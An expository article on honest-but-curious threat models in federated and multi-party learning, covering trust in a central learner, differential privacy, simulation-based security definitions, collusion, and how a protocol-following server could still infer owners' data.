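# Honest-but-curious threat models in federated and multi-party learning: what a central learner is trusted to do

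## Several data owners, one learner, and what each is trusted with

In federated learning, several parties train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own data. A central party sends out the current model, and the data holders work out how to change it to fit their records and send back only those changes. The term dates from 2016 and at first meant training across mobile phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened it to any group of participants under a central server, including companies and hospitals. The organisations that hold the records are the data owners. The central party is the learner, though many papers call it the server, coordinator or aggregator.

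Designers of such a system have to decide what the learner might do wrong. They usually assume it is honest but curious, meaning that it carries out the agreed computation but may study everything it receives.

Three banks may want to train one model to detect card fraud. Each sees only its own customers' transactions, so a model trained on all three datasets would have more data to learn from. But the banks compete, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation increasingly stop them from sharing customer data without consent. Wu, Farokhi and colleagues (2019) study this case in *The Value of Collaboration in Convex Machine Learning with Differential Privacy*, with 30,000 card transactions at each bank and a learner that can query all three.

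### One round of training

A model of this kind is a list of numbers, called its parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving every parameter a small step against its slope.

In each round the learner sends the current parameters, θ[k], to the three banks. Each bank computes the gradient of the loss on each of its own records and returns the average, which we can write Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃. The learner weights each reply by the bank's number of records and takes a step:

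θ[k+1] = θ[k] − ρ · (n₁Q₁ + n₂Q₂ + n₃Q₃) / n

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of records, n is their total, and ρ is the step size. Wu and colleagues also allow a term that penalises large parameters, which the learner can compute without anyone's data. Suppose the model has one parameter, currently 2.0, the step size is 0.1, and the banks reply 4, 1 and −2. If the banks hold equal numbers of records, the average is 1 and the parameter moves to 1.9. If the first bank held 60,000 records and the others 15,000 each, the weighted average would be 2.5 and the parameter would move to 1.75.

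The weighted average is exactly the gradient the learner would have computed with all 90,000 records in one place, so the procedure loses no accuracy unless someone adds noise to the replies. Common variants do not match that gradient computation exactly. In Federated Averaging, for example, each owner takes several steps on its own data and returns changed parameters for the learner to average, which reduces communication. Either kind of reply, a gradient or changed parameters, is called an update.

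Banks are unusual participants in federated learning, which developed around phones. Training across organisations is called "cross-silo", and training across phones "cross-device". Avent and colleagues put the typical number of organisations in a joint project at 2 to 100, compared with as many as ten billion devices, and *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) likewise gives "within a hundred". A phone will probably join only once and may drop out halfway, whereas a bank is known by name, is almost always online and can answer in every round. The learner therefore collects a long series of replies computed from the same bank's records.

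How the data are split among the owners also matters. The three banks hold the same columns (amount, time, merchant) for different transactions. This split by rows is called horizontal federated learning. In a split by columns, called vertical federated learning, the owners hold different facts about the same people. Avent and colleagues give the example of a local bank and a local shop with customers in common. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives another, in which one party has patients' medical records and the other has their genetic data. The round described above does not work for a column split, because neither party can compute a gradient from half a record. The parties first have to match their records and then exchange intermediate results, sometimes without a central learner. Wu and colleagues cover only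 row splits.

### The trust assumption as first stated

In Wu and colleagues' version, the owners trust neither each other nor the learner with their private datasets, but they trust the learner "to train the model correctly". *The Cost of Privacy in Asynchronous Differentially-Private Machine Learning* (Farokhi, Wu and colleagues, 2020) keeps this assumption for a learner that deals with one owner at a time, and adds that the learner trains correctly "based on a specified algorithm". The addition is useful because it ties "correctly" to a procedure set beforehand rather than to whether the model turns out well.

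Wu and colleagues suggest a central bank or a government as the learner for banks, and the electricity market operator as the learner for electricity retailers. Farokhi and colleagues add a government organisation for health data. None of these bodies competes with the data owners, so it is plausible that they would follow the algorithm. Neither paper offers evidence that they would, though, and Farokhi and colleagues concede that in more general settings the learner would need incentives to do so.

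Both papers say much less about the owners' honesty, yet the method depends on it, because a bank that sent invented gradients would spoil the model for everyone. *MYSTIKO* (Jayaram, Verma and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system from IBM Research, states its assumptions about the owners explicitly. It assumes that participants follow the protocol, do not collude with the coordinator and do not try to skew the model, but may try to reconstruct one another's data. It assumes the coordinator is honest but curious too. One example is a multinational bank whose national subsidiaries want a common fraud model but may not move data across borders. Good behaviour is much easier to assume among subsidiaries of the same parent company than among rival banks.

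*Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) still assumes an aggregator that performs its assigned tasks honestly but tries to learn the users' individual models. It also considers a malicious aggregator.

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo federated learning projects. Every deployment they came across had a single trusted coordinator, usually the data owner that led the consortium, and sometimes a software platform shared the work. Unlike a central bank standing above the participants, a coordinator that is also a data owner may gain commercially from what it sees.

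All the projects also rested on legal contracts. Kuo and colleagues point out that a contract does not block an attack but gives the other parties a legal way to retaliate, and the participants found this enough to go ahead. One platform told them it was not using privacy-enhancing technologies because its collaborations did not require them. Partners therefore seem to trust some real coordinators more than the honest-but-curious assumption does, relying on them not to pry into the data as well as to follow the protocol. However, the sample is small, and only three of the 21 worked mainly on finance.

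### Confidentiality and correctness

Trusting a party with confidentiality means letting it see the data and relying on it not to misuse them. Trusting it with correctness means relying on it to do the agreed computation. Under the honest-but-curious assumption, the data owners trust the learner with correctness but not with confidentiality. Each kind of trust can exist without the other, so an owner can rely on the learner to follow the protocol without being willing to show it the data.

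A smart contract is a program on a blockchain. Many computers run copies of it, so no single operator can quietly change the result. Avent and colleagues discuss using one to average the owners' updates in place of a central server. The three banks could trust the contract to compute the average correctly but not to keep anything secret, because data on platforms such as Ethereum are public by default.

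Homomorphic encryption gives the opposite case, because it lets the learner add up encrypted numbers without reading them but does not ensure that it adds them correctly. If the three banks encrypt their gradients under a key that the learner does not have, the learner cannot read what they send. But it could leave out one bank's gradient or count another's twice, and the banks would decrypt a wrong sum that looked ordinary. Avent and colleagues therefore treat verifiability, a party's ability to prove that it did what it should have done, as a separate problem with its own tools.

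So accepting the assumption settles only correctness. The owner's records still need some protection from a learner that reads every reply.

### Differential privacy

*Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) shows how averages can reveal individual records. A company with 25 employees announces that their average salary is $500,000, then hires one more person and updates the figure to $505,000. Neither average alone reveals the newcomer's salary, but anyone with both can calculate it: 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. A learner could do the same subtraction with a bank's average gradient if it obtained the gradient with and without one record. Fioretto and colleagues conclude that no method that always gives exact answers can be private, and that the answers need some randomness.

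Differential privacy makes this precise. Let M be the randomised procedure by which an owner answers, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set Y of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ Y]

Changing a single record can change the probability of anything the learner sees by at most a factor set by ε, the privacy budget. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Wu and colleagues apply this guarantee to an owner's whole series of replies, and report their main results at ε = 1 for card fraud and ε = 10 for setting loan interest rates. The limit at ε = 10 is so loose that the guarantee by itself gives a borrower very little protection.

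The promise has limits even when ε is small. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) give the example of a study that finds smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but differential privacy does not count this as a breach because the premium would have risen whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, a fraud model may flag purchases at a certain kind of shop, which will affect customers whose records no bank used.

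The definition also protects only the unit in which D and D′ differ, which here is one record, or one card payment. If a customer has ten payments in the data, a budget of 1 per record guarantees only a budget of 10 for all ten. An owner can choose a larger unit, such as all of one person's records or the owner's whole dataset, but has to add more noise to protect it.

The basic way to meet the definition is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric, peaks at zero and has density exp(−|w|/b) / (2b) at w. Suppose a bank wants to reveal how many of its 30,000 transactions were fraudulent, and the true count is 300. Changing one record changes the count by at most 1, so a noise scale of b = 1/ε is enough. The reported number then falls within 3 of the truth 95 per cent of the time if ε = 1, and within 30 if ε = 0.1.

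We can see why this works by comparing true counts of 300 and 299. Adding noise to each gives a distribution of possible reports, and the two distributions have the same shape but are shifted by one. A report of 302 requires noise of 2 if the true count is 300, and 3 if it is 299. At ε = 1, the densities are e⁻²/2 and e⁻³/2, so their ratio is e. In general, lecture notes from Boston University state that the ratio of the two densities lies between e^−ε and e^ε at every point.

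Large owners have an advantage because their proportions need less noise. One record can change a count by 1, but it can change a proportion among 30,000 records by only 1/30,000, so the noise on the proportion can be 30,000 times smaller. The same is true of an average gradient if there is a limit on how large any record's gradient can be.

Repeated answers weaken the protection that noise provides. If a bank answered the same counting question 100 times, with fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, the learner could average the answers and recover the true count almost exactly. Dwork and Roth warn that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy". Under the composition rule, the budgets of successive answers add up, so those 100 answers use a total budget of 100. To stay within a total of 1, the bank would have to give each answer a budget of 0.01, and a single answer could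 then easily be off by 300, as much as the count itself.

Training takes many rounds, and each round uses the same owners' records. Wu and colleagues therefore have the owners agree on the number of rounds, T, in advance and give each reply a privacy budget of ε/T. They note that some earlier work used the full ε in every round, which guarantees only εT overall. Budgets also add up across owners, so if the same record could appear in two banks' datasets, each bank would have to halve its budget for that record to get the intended protection. Wu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no two owners hold the same record. They argue that timestamps and amounts make card payments unique, and that a household buys its power from one retailer.

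The US standards agency NIST calls differential privacy relatively mature and notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau use it, but also says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) contains the agency's advice on how to judge claims of differential privacy.

A further rule, which matters most for a curious learner, is that whatever anyone computes from an ε-private reply is still ε-private, as long as they do not go back to the records. If each bank adds its noise before it replies, the learner can average the replies, update the model and publish the result without using up any more of the privacy budget. It can also keep every reply, compare one round with another and combine the replies with other files it holds, which could be extensive if the learner is a central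 bank. What the replies add to its knowledge of any one record still stays within the same limit.

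## What honest-but-curious means exactly

A curious learner can study the owners' replies, any data it brought to the computation, and a record of its own random choices. Cryptographers call all of this a party's view, and they use it to define security against honest-but-curious parties, which they also call semi-honest.

*A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines a party's view as its private input, its random choices and all the messages it received during the run. The messages it sent add no information, because the party can recompute them from the rest. A party that follows the protocol can learn only what it can compute from its view, so the worst it can do is give the whole view to an analyst. Parties that collude pool their views.

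A party's random choices matter when noise protects the data. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) considers training in which each owner adds noise to its update and the learner averages the results. If all the owners but one collude, they know their own updates and noise, so they can subtract both from the average. This leaves the last owner's update with only that owner's noise on it.

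### Security by simulation

A coalition should learn nothing from a protocol beyond the result it was meant to get. This is hard to state precisely because the coalition may already know a good deal. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) gives the example of someone who intercepts an encrypted message and knows beforehand that the text is in English, which is not a flaw in the encryption.

Cryptographers define security against honest-but-curious parties by comparing two worlds. In the ideal world, all the parties give their inputs to a trusted outsider, who computes the agreed function and returns the outputs. In the real world, the parties run the protocol among themselves. The protocol is secure if a program called a simulator, given only the inputs and outputs of a coalition of curious parties, can produce a fake view of the protocol that nobody can tell from the coalition's real one.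 If a simulator exists, the messages tell the coalition nothing beyond what its own inputs and outputs reveal, because it could have made up equally good messages itself.

Evans and colleagues write this as a comparison between two lines, for n parties with inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

Real: { Vᵢ : i in C }, (y₁, …, yₙ)

Ideal: Sim(C, { (xᵢ, yᵢ) : i in C }), (y₁, …, yₙ)

C is the coalition, Vᵢ is the view of party i, and yᵢ is its output. On the first line, the views and outputs come from a run in which everyone followed the protocol. On the second line, the outputs come from the agreed function, and Sim is the simulator, which receives only the coalition's membership, inputs and outputs. The protocol is secure against honest-but-curious parties if there is a simulator that makes the two lines indistinguishable for every coalition and all possible inputs.

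"Indistinguishable" usually means that no practical algorithm can tell the two lines apart with more than a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any power of the security parameter, a number, typically 128 or 256, that governs how hard the encryption is to break. Some simple protocols do better and make the two lines exactly alike.

Both lines include everyone's outputs as well as the coalition's view because some leaks are visible only when the two are considered together. *Definitions and Oblivious Transfer* (Lindell, 2015) shows this with a small example in which party A should output a random bit and party B should learn nothing. In a bad protocol, A picks the bit and also sends it to B. B's view alone is just a random bit, which a simulator can fake by tossing a coin. But the bit B really received always matches A's output, whereas the fake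 one matches only half the time, so including A's output exposes the leak. Training with added noise is also random, so it needs the full comparison. For a function with no randomness, it is enough to check separately that the outputs are right and that a simulator can fake each coalition's view.

The plain training round described earlier fails this test if the learner is meant to get only the new model. The three banks, with equal numbers of records, replied 4, 1 and −2, so the average was 1 and the parameter moved from 2.0 to 1.9. A simulator given the two parameter values can work out the average but not the replies, because 1, 1 and 1 would have the same average, as would 10, −5 and −2. The learner's real view therefore contains more information than its output. If a designer declared the three replies to be the learner's official output, the protocol would pass trivially, but the proof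 would not guarantee the privacy of those replies.

### A sum passed around a ring

Cohen, in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, uses a protocol for adding private numbers to show what the definition requires and how a coalition can break the protocol. Suppose four banks want to know their total number of cases of a new fraud without revealing their own counts. The counts are 12, 30, 25 and 8, and everyone knows that the total is below 100. The banks do their arithmetic modulo 100, going back to 0 after 99.

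Bank 1 picks a random mask between 0 and 99, say 71, and adds it to its count. Each of the other banks then adds its count to the number it receives and passes the result on.

| Bank | Own count | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | – | 12 + 71 = 83 |
| 2 | 30 | 83 | 83 + 30 = 113, which becomes 13 |
| 3 | 25 | 13 | 13 + 25 = 38 |
| 4 | 8 | 38 | 38 + 8 = 46 |

Bank 4 passes 46 back to bank 1, which subtracts the mask. The result is −25, or 75 modulo 100, and bank 1 announces it.

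Bank 2 has received 83. If bank 1's count is 12, the mask must be 71, and if the count is 50, the mask must be 33. Every possible count goes with exactly one mask, and all the masks were equally likely, so bank 2 learns nothing about the count from 83. In the same way, the mask covers the numbers that banks 3 and 4 receive. Bank 1 knows the mask, but it receives only the masked total.

To fake bank 3's view, the simulator draws a random number from 0 to 99 as the message from bank 2 and includes the announced total, 75. To fake bank 1's view, it draws a random mask and adds the total to it. Both fakes have exactly the same distribution as the real views, so the protocol is perfectly secure against any single honest-but-curious bank.

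If banks 2 and 4, the neighbours of bank 3, pool their views, they can work out bank 3's count. Bank 2 passed on 13 and bank 4 received 38, so bank 3 must have added 25. In the ideal world they would know only their own counts and the total, which leaves 37 cases for banks 1 and 3 together. Those 37 could be split in 38 ways, and a simulator cannot tell which split is right. In the actual protocol, the coalition also learns bank 1's count, because 37 − 25 = 12.

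Of the six possible pairs of banks, only the two pairs on opposite sides of the ring can do this. Banks 2 and 3 together, for example, learn only what they could work out from the total anyway. Nobody can know in advance which banks will collude, so the usual convention is to choose a number t and require security against every coalition of up to t parties. The ring meets this requirement only for t = 1.

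Other protocols tolerate much more collusion. Cohen lists general results showing that honest-but-curious parties can compute any function with perfect security as long as fewer than half of them collude. If they also use a standard cryptographic building block, they can withstand collusion by all but one party, though only against attackers with realistic computing power.

### Whether the learner can join the coalition

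With a central learner, a guarantee must specify more than the size of the coalition. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon, 2026) shows why, although its subject is how to tune the encryption. In its setting, data owners such as banks and hospitals use homomorphic encryption and all hold the same decryption key, because they need it to read the combined model.

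On its own, the learner sees only encrypted numbers. Several owners colluding without the learner see the combined model and can subtract their own updates from it. But if the learner colludes with even one owner, together they have every encrypted update and the key to read them. Saengtong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the learner is honest but curious, and that the owners are honest and do not collude with it. The whole guarantee depends on the learner and owners not colluding. It would fail even without collusion between separate parties if the learner were itself one of the owners, which is the usual arrangement in the projects that Kuo and colleagues looked at.

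Yıldırım and colleagues treat both the owners and the learner as honest but curious. They criticise an earlier shared-key scheme for this weakness, and in their own scheme each owner holds one share of the key, so decryption requires all of them. They say the protocol withstands collusion among all but one of the owners. However, their main threat model assumes that the learner does not collude with the owners, and only an appendix covers the case where it does. This matters because the learner adds noise to the model before the owners decrypt it, so a coalition that included the learner would know the noise and could remove it.

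Both papers defend their choice by citing regulation, but of different parties. Saengtong and colleagues argue that the owners are regulated organisations with little reason to misbehave. Yıldırım and colleagues argue that large, heavily regulated institutions usually run the server and are unlikely to collude. Neither paper tests the claim. In banking, the argument would apply to both the banks and the central bank, so it gives little help in deciding which of them to trust.

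In *LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026), only some of the data owners are honest but curious, and these try to reconstruct other owners' data from the shared model. The server is "fully trusted", meaning that it combines the updates correctly and does not try to compromise anyone's privacy. Yet the paper also presents it as an advantage that each owner adds noise before replying, so that the server cannot analyse the individual models. A fully trusted server would make that protection unnecessary, because it could add the noise itself after combining the updates, which Li and colleagues say disturbs the model least. The method therefore makes more sense for a curious server than for the trusted one the paper assumes.

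*Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) uses the term in the more common way, for a curious aggregator. So an owner can learn fairly little about a system from the label "honest-but-curious" alone. The owner also needs to know which parties the label covers, how many of them may collude, and whether the learner may be among them.

### Correctness, inputs and malicious parties

If everyone follows the protocol, the result is correct, because each party uses its real input and the output is the agreed function of those inputs. Lindell's 2015 slides call correctness, independence of inputs and fairness "non-issues" in this model. Independence of inputs means that no party can choose its input based on someone else's, and fairness means that if one party gets the result, everyone does.

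Some tasks become trivial. As Lindell's 2017 tutorial notes, a group that needs a fair coin toss can let one member toss the coin and announce the result. A party that has to commit to a number now and reveal it later can just remember it, since it will give the true number.

However, a small departure from the rules can void the guarantee. In oblivious transfer, a sender has two secrets and a receiver gets only the one it chooses, without the sender finding out which. In one version from Lindell's slides, the receiver sends two public keys but has the private key for only one. The sender encrypts each secret under a different key, so the receiver can decrypt only one. But a receiver that secretly generates both private keys can decrypt both. Lindell finds the same flaw in a related protocol and notes that the sender there cannot detect it.

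He calls the model very weak, but still useful for preventing accidental leaks between parties that basically trust each other. Evans and colleagues add the case of a party that everyone trusts today but whose storage an intruder might break into later. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2009) consider the model suitable only where the participants essentially trust each other, which is not obviously true of rival banks.

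A malicious party may do anything at all. In the ring, bank 1 is the first to see the total, and it could announce 60 instead of 75 or keep the answer to itself. Bank 3 could add 40 instead of its true count of 25. A protocol that is secure against malicious parties deals with these three kinds of cheating differently:

- It rules out the false announcement, because no party in the ideal world can change what the trusted outsider tells the others.
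- It cannot always rule out silence. Unless a majority of the parties are honest, fairness is impossible in general, so the usual definition lets a malicious coalition see its output first and then decide whether the others get theirs.
- It does nothing about the false count. In the ideal world, too, a malicious party can give the outsider any input it likes.

This last limit is important for training. Even the strongest cryptographic definition allows a bank to compute its gradients from invented records.

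In the formal definition, the simulator for honest-but-curious parties has to deal with only one known program, the protocol itself. For malicious parties, there must be a simulator for every program the coalition might run. The simulator also chooses which inputs the coalition gives to the outsider, because a malicious party may not use its official input. Protection is harder to achieve against malicious parties. In Cohen's list, perfect security for every function requires that fewer than a third of the parties are malicious, compared with fewer than half for honest-but-curious parties. Aumann and Lindell propose an intermediate model of covert parties, which are willing to cheat but do not want to be caught.

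### When the stronger definition is not stronger

Hazay and Lindell (2010) point out in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* that, under the standard definitions, a protocol that is secure against malicious parties is not necessarily secure against honest-but-curious ones. This is surprising, since a malicious party is free to follow the protocol.

A protocol with two banks and one account shows how it can fail. Bank 1 has a bit a, which is 1 if it has flagged the account as suspicious, and bank 2 has a matching bit b. Bank 2 should learn whether both banks have flagged the account, and bank 1 should learn nothing. Bank 1 simply sends a to bank 2, which works out the answer.

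This protocol meets the definition for malicious parties. In the ideal world, a malicious bank 2 can tell the outsider that its bit is 1, whatever it really is, and get back "a and 1", which is a. The simulator can do the same, so it can always reproduce the message that bank 2 sees in the real protocol. A malicious bank 1 can only choose which bit to send, and it has that choice in the ideal world too.

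But the protocol fails the honest-but-curious definition. Suppose bank 2 has not flagged the account, so b is 0. The outsider's answer is then 0 whether or not bank 1 has flagged it. The simulator is given only these two zeros and must produce a message equal to a, which it cannot determine from them. The earlier trick is not available here, because an honest-but-curious party has to use its real input.

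Hazay and Lindell fix this by letting a semi-honest party change its input. The simulator can then submit 1 and learn a, so the crude protocol passes, and security against malicious parties again implies security against semi-honest ones. This change loosens the definition without making the protocol more private. Bank 2 still sees bank 1's flag on accounts that bank 2 has not flagged, so a proof of security against malicious parties does not guarantee that those flags stay hidden.

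### How to compute, and what to compute

All these definitions compare a protocol with a trusted outsider who returns the agreed result, so anything the result itself reveals does not count as a violation. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2008) makes this point by separating the question of what to compute from that of how to compute it. Secure computation addresses only the second question.

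Suppose two banks with counts of 40 and 35 use a protocol that reveals only their total. Each can subtract its own count from 75 to get the other's. The protocol may still be flawless, and a simulator can easily fake either bank's view, because it can work out the other bank's count from the bank's own input and output. Similarly, in a ring of three banks, two that collude can learn the third's count even though the ring is formally secure against them.

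Protecting the counts requires changing the function, for example by adding Laplace noise to the total. If each count can be anything from 0 to 100, one bank can change the total by up to 100, so the noise needs a scale of 100 at ε = 1. The reported total would then be off by more than 300 about one time in twenty. With two banks, the true total is at most 200, so this much noise would make the reported total useless. With 1,000 banks, the total could be as high as 100,000, and the same noise would matter much less.

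The natural recipe is therefore to choose a differentially private function first and then find a secure protocol for it. Beimel and colleagues also give a definition that covers both steps at once, by applying the differential-privacy limit to a coalition's view. A protocol is (t, ε)-differentially private if the following holds for every coalition T of up to t parties, every set S of possible views, and any two lists of inputs x and x′ that differ only in the entry of one party outside T:

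P[View_T(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[View_T(x′) ∈ S]

Differential privacy and the simulation definition are each stricter than the other in one respect. Simulation allows the ring to reveal its exact total, but that total is not differentially private for any ε, since changing one count from 25 to 24 changes the total from 75 to 74 with certainty. Simulation also requires that a coalition cannot distinguish any two sets of inputs in which its own inputs and outputs are the same, however much the other parties' inputs differ, while differential privacy limits only what happens when one party's input changes.

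That allows protocols with fewer messages. Beimel and colleagues study n parties that each hold a 0 or a 1 and want an approximate count. If an error of around √n is acceptable, a differentially private protocol needs a number of messages roughly proportional to n. For a natural class of approximations, a comparably accurate protocol that also satisfies the simulation definition needs at least nt/4 messages, where t is the maximum coalition size. With 1,000 parties and coalitions of up to 100, that is 25,000 messages. When the error must be much smaller than √n and the parties can exchange only a few rounds of messages, the two-step recipe does just as well.

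## What an obedient learner may still choose, keep and reuse

The honest-but-curious assumption restricts a learner only as far as the protocol specifies what it must do. For example, a learner that runs extra training rounds breaks the three banks' agreement if the agreement fixes the number of rounds, but is still honest if the agreement lets the learner choose.

### Duties and permissions

The training algorithm of Wu and colleagues gives the learner four main duties:

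- It asks every owner for a gradient at the same parameters, θ[k], so it must send all the banks the same model.
- It multiplies each reply by that owner's share of the records, so it may not give one bank extra weight.
- It stops after T rounds, a number that all the owners agreed on before training.
- It adds up replies from a fixed list of owners, so it may not invent a fourth bank and write that bank's replies itself.

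*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the learner's duties more generally. Its honest-but-curious learner does not change the model, loss function or training procedure, or interfere with what runs on the owners' computers.

None of these duties limits what the learner does with the replies afterwards. It may keep every message forever, combine them with data from elsewhere, and analyse them years later with methods that do not exist yet. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) describes a semi-honest attacker as one who can inspect all the data seen by the parties it controls and who knows everything about the program they run. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) also lets the learner store and study each owner's updates separately, although training needs only the average.

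Unlike the "fully trusted" server of Li and colleagues, an honest-but-curious learner makes no promise about its aims.

### Choices the protocol may leave open

In the standard arrangement, the learner chooses the task, sets up the model, controls the parameters it sends out and picks the participants for each round, as Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) note in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*. Their attack deliberately manipulates these parameters, which they class as dishonest.

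Choices that a protocol leaves to the learner also weaken security proofs, because a proof against honest-but-curious parties covers only the program the protocol specifies. If the learner may choose the starting parameters, for example, each choice gives a different program that still follows the protocol, and a proof for one does not cover the others.

Papers differ on whether an honest-but-curious learner may choose the model's design. Geiping and colleagues do not let it change the design to suit an attack, whereas *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) lets it prescribe a design that helps one. In the 2026 paper, the owners adapt a large image model by training only a small set of added parameters, so their updates give the learner less information about the images. Before training starts, the learner therefore specifies further trainable parameters that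 help it work out where each patch of an image belongs. On a standard set of small images, this improved the learner's reconstructions by about 10 decibels, cutting the squared error to roughly a tenth.

Badiya and colleagues still call this learner honest but curious. They argue that it hides nothing from the owners, who would probably accept the design because it makes the model more accurate. *No More Guessing* (2026) studies a learner that it calls malicious, yet this learner has less freedom over the model's design. It alters the parameters but may not add layers or change how they connect.

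| Work | Label for the learner | May it shape the design to help an attack? | May it tamper with the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Honest-but-curious | No | No |
| Badiya and colleagues | Honest-but-curious | Yes, before training | No |
| *No More Guessing* | Malicious | No | Yes |

Geiping and colleagues' rule is hard to apply because it depends on the learner's motive. An extra layer would be allowed if the learner added it for accuracy but forbidden if the learner added it to read the images, and the owners see only the layer, not the reason for it. Ordinary design choices also affect privacy. Geiping and colleagues found that wider networks allowed better reconstructions, and that zero-padding, a common way of handling the edges of an image, helped reveal where objects were. A rule about who approves the design is easier to apply than one based on motive.

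In *Dancing in the Dark*, Fung, Grant and colleagues (2018) split the learner's job between a "curator", which defines the task, and a short-lived "broker", which runs the rounds and then shuts down. The curator no longer sees who sent which update, but it still defines the model, so the data owners need a say in the design.

Each reply uses some of the privacy budget, so extra rounds can exceed it. If the banks divide a total budget of 1 evenly over 100 rounds, running 150 rounds would use 1.5. A bank can prevent this by refusing to answer the 101st query. But training often continues until the model reaches a target accuracy, as Yıldırım and colleagues describe. The bank then does not know in advance how many replies its budget must cover.

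Even a fixed number of rounds limits only one run, and developers often need several. Jayaram and colleagues point out that accuracy under differential privacy depends on careful choices of step size, batch size and the limit on each gradient. If the learner tries five step sizes, with a full run at ε = 1 for each, it uses a total budget of 5. Wu and colleagues ran their own algorithm a hundred times to measure how much the results varied. This did no harm on public datasets, but a hundred runs at ε = 1 on the banks' private records would use a budget of 100. The owners therefore need a single budget that covers all runs on their records.

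The protocol should also state who receives the finished model. Yıldırım and colleagues let only the owners see the decrypted model, whereas Fung and colleagues' broker publishes it. Wu and colleagues' algorithm leaves the final parameters with the learner and has no step for passing them on. A proof by simulation allows each party to learn whatever follows from its own output, so unless the protocol states the learner's output, nobody can tell what the learner was allowed to learn.

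### Starting parameters that reveal more

Suppose the banks train a fraud detector that gives each payment a score of ax + b, where x is the amount. The label y is +1 for fraud and −1 for a legitimate payment. For this kind of model, Wu and colleagues use the loss max(0, 1 − y(ax + b)). A payment that the model classifies correctly by a clear margin has zero loss and adds nothing to the gradient. Any other payment adds −yx to the gradient for a and −y to the gradient for b.

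One bank has 30,000 payments, one of which, for €840, is fraudulent. If the learner starts with a and b both at zero, every payment contributes to the bank's average, and the fraudulent one is hard to pick out. If it starts with a = 0 and b = −2, the model scores every payment as clearly legitimate, so the 29,999 legitimate payments contribute nothing to the average. The bank then replies with −840/30,000 for a and −1/30,000 for b, and dividing the first by the second gives exactly 840, the amount of the fraudulent payment. Yet this starting point looks reasonable, because most payments are legitimate.

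Whether the learner has broken the rules depends on the line of the protocol that sets the starting parameters. In Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, that line is only "Initialize θ[1]", so the learner has complied. Farokhi and colleagues' algorithm sets all the starting parameters to zero, so under it the learner would have cheated. Geiping and colleagues forbid parameters that do not represent the learned model, but before the first round there is no learned model to compare them with. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) requires a passive learner to send an "unmodified model", which also has no earlier model to be compared with at the start, although the paper's tests use a standard random starting point.

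The missing clause is one that fixes the model's starting values. Zeros work for the fraud detector above, but a neural network usually needs random values, because units that start out identical tend to stay identical. Telling the learner to choose them at random is not enough. In *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation*, Canetti, Feige and colleagues (1996) show why, using a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A party that has to pick a random number r can pick s instead and announce r = f(s). To everyone else r looks random, but the party also knows s, which the others can't easily work out from r. Canetti and colleagues call such a party "honest-looking" and treat it as a kind of semi-honest party, although the usual definition requires a semi-honest party to make the random choice as instructed. The owners can avoid the problem by supplying the random seed themselves.

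Noise can also protect the €840 payment. At ε = 1 and T = 100, the noise scale in Wu and colleagues' method is 200 times the most any one record can add to the reply. This scale works here for any starting point because a payment's contribution does not grow with a or b. In their loan-rate model, the contribution does grow, so the owners would also need to agree on a range for the parameters.

### Subtracting one total from another

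Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the learner the sum of the owners' updates but no single update. Suppose the learner trains with owners A, B and C and sees a total of 49. If it then trains with only A and B and sees 42, it can subtract to find that C's update is 7.

The subtraction is exact if A and B send the same updates both times. This happens in the first round of two runs that start from the same parameters, if the owners use all their records and add no noise. Fixing the starting parameters, which solved the previous problem, therefore makes this one worse. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler and colleagues, 2021) describes the same attack across the rounds of a single run. There it gives an approximate answer when the owners' models change little between rounds, for example near the end of training.

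The learner breaks no rule by choosing the participants if the protocol lets it. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) promises that the servers learn only the total in each round. It argues that many rounds are as safe as one because each round uses fresh randomness. That is a good reason to think that comparing the hidden shares across rounds reveals nothing. But the protocol reveals the totals on purpose, and the learner can compare those too. If two rounds differ by one participant and everyone else submits the same values, subtracting one total from the other gives that participant's value. The paper's further claim that no private information leaks over many rounds therefore does not follow.

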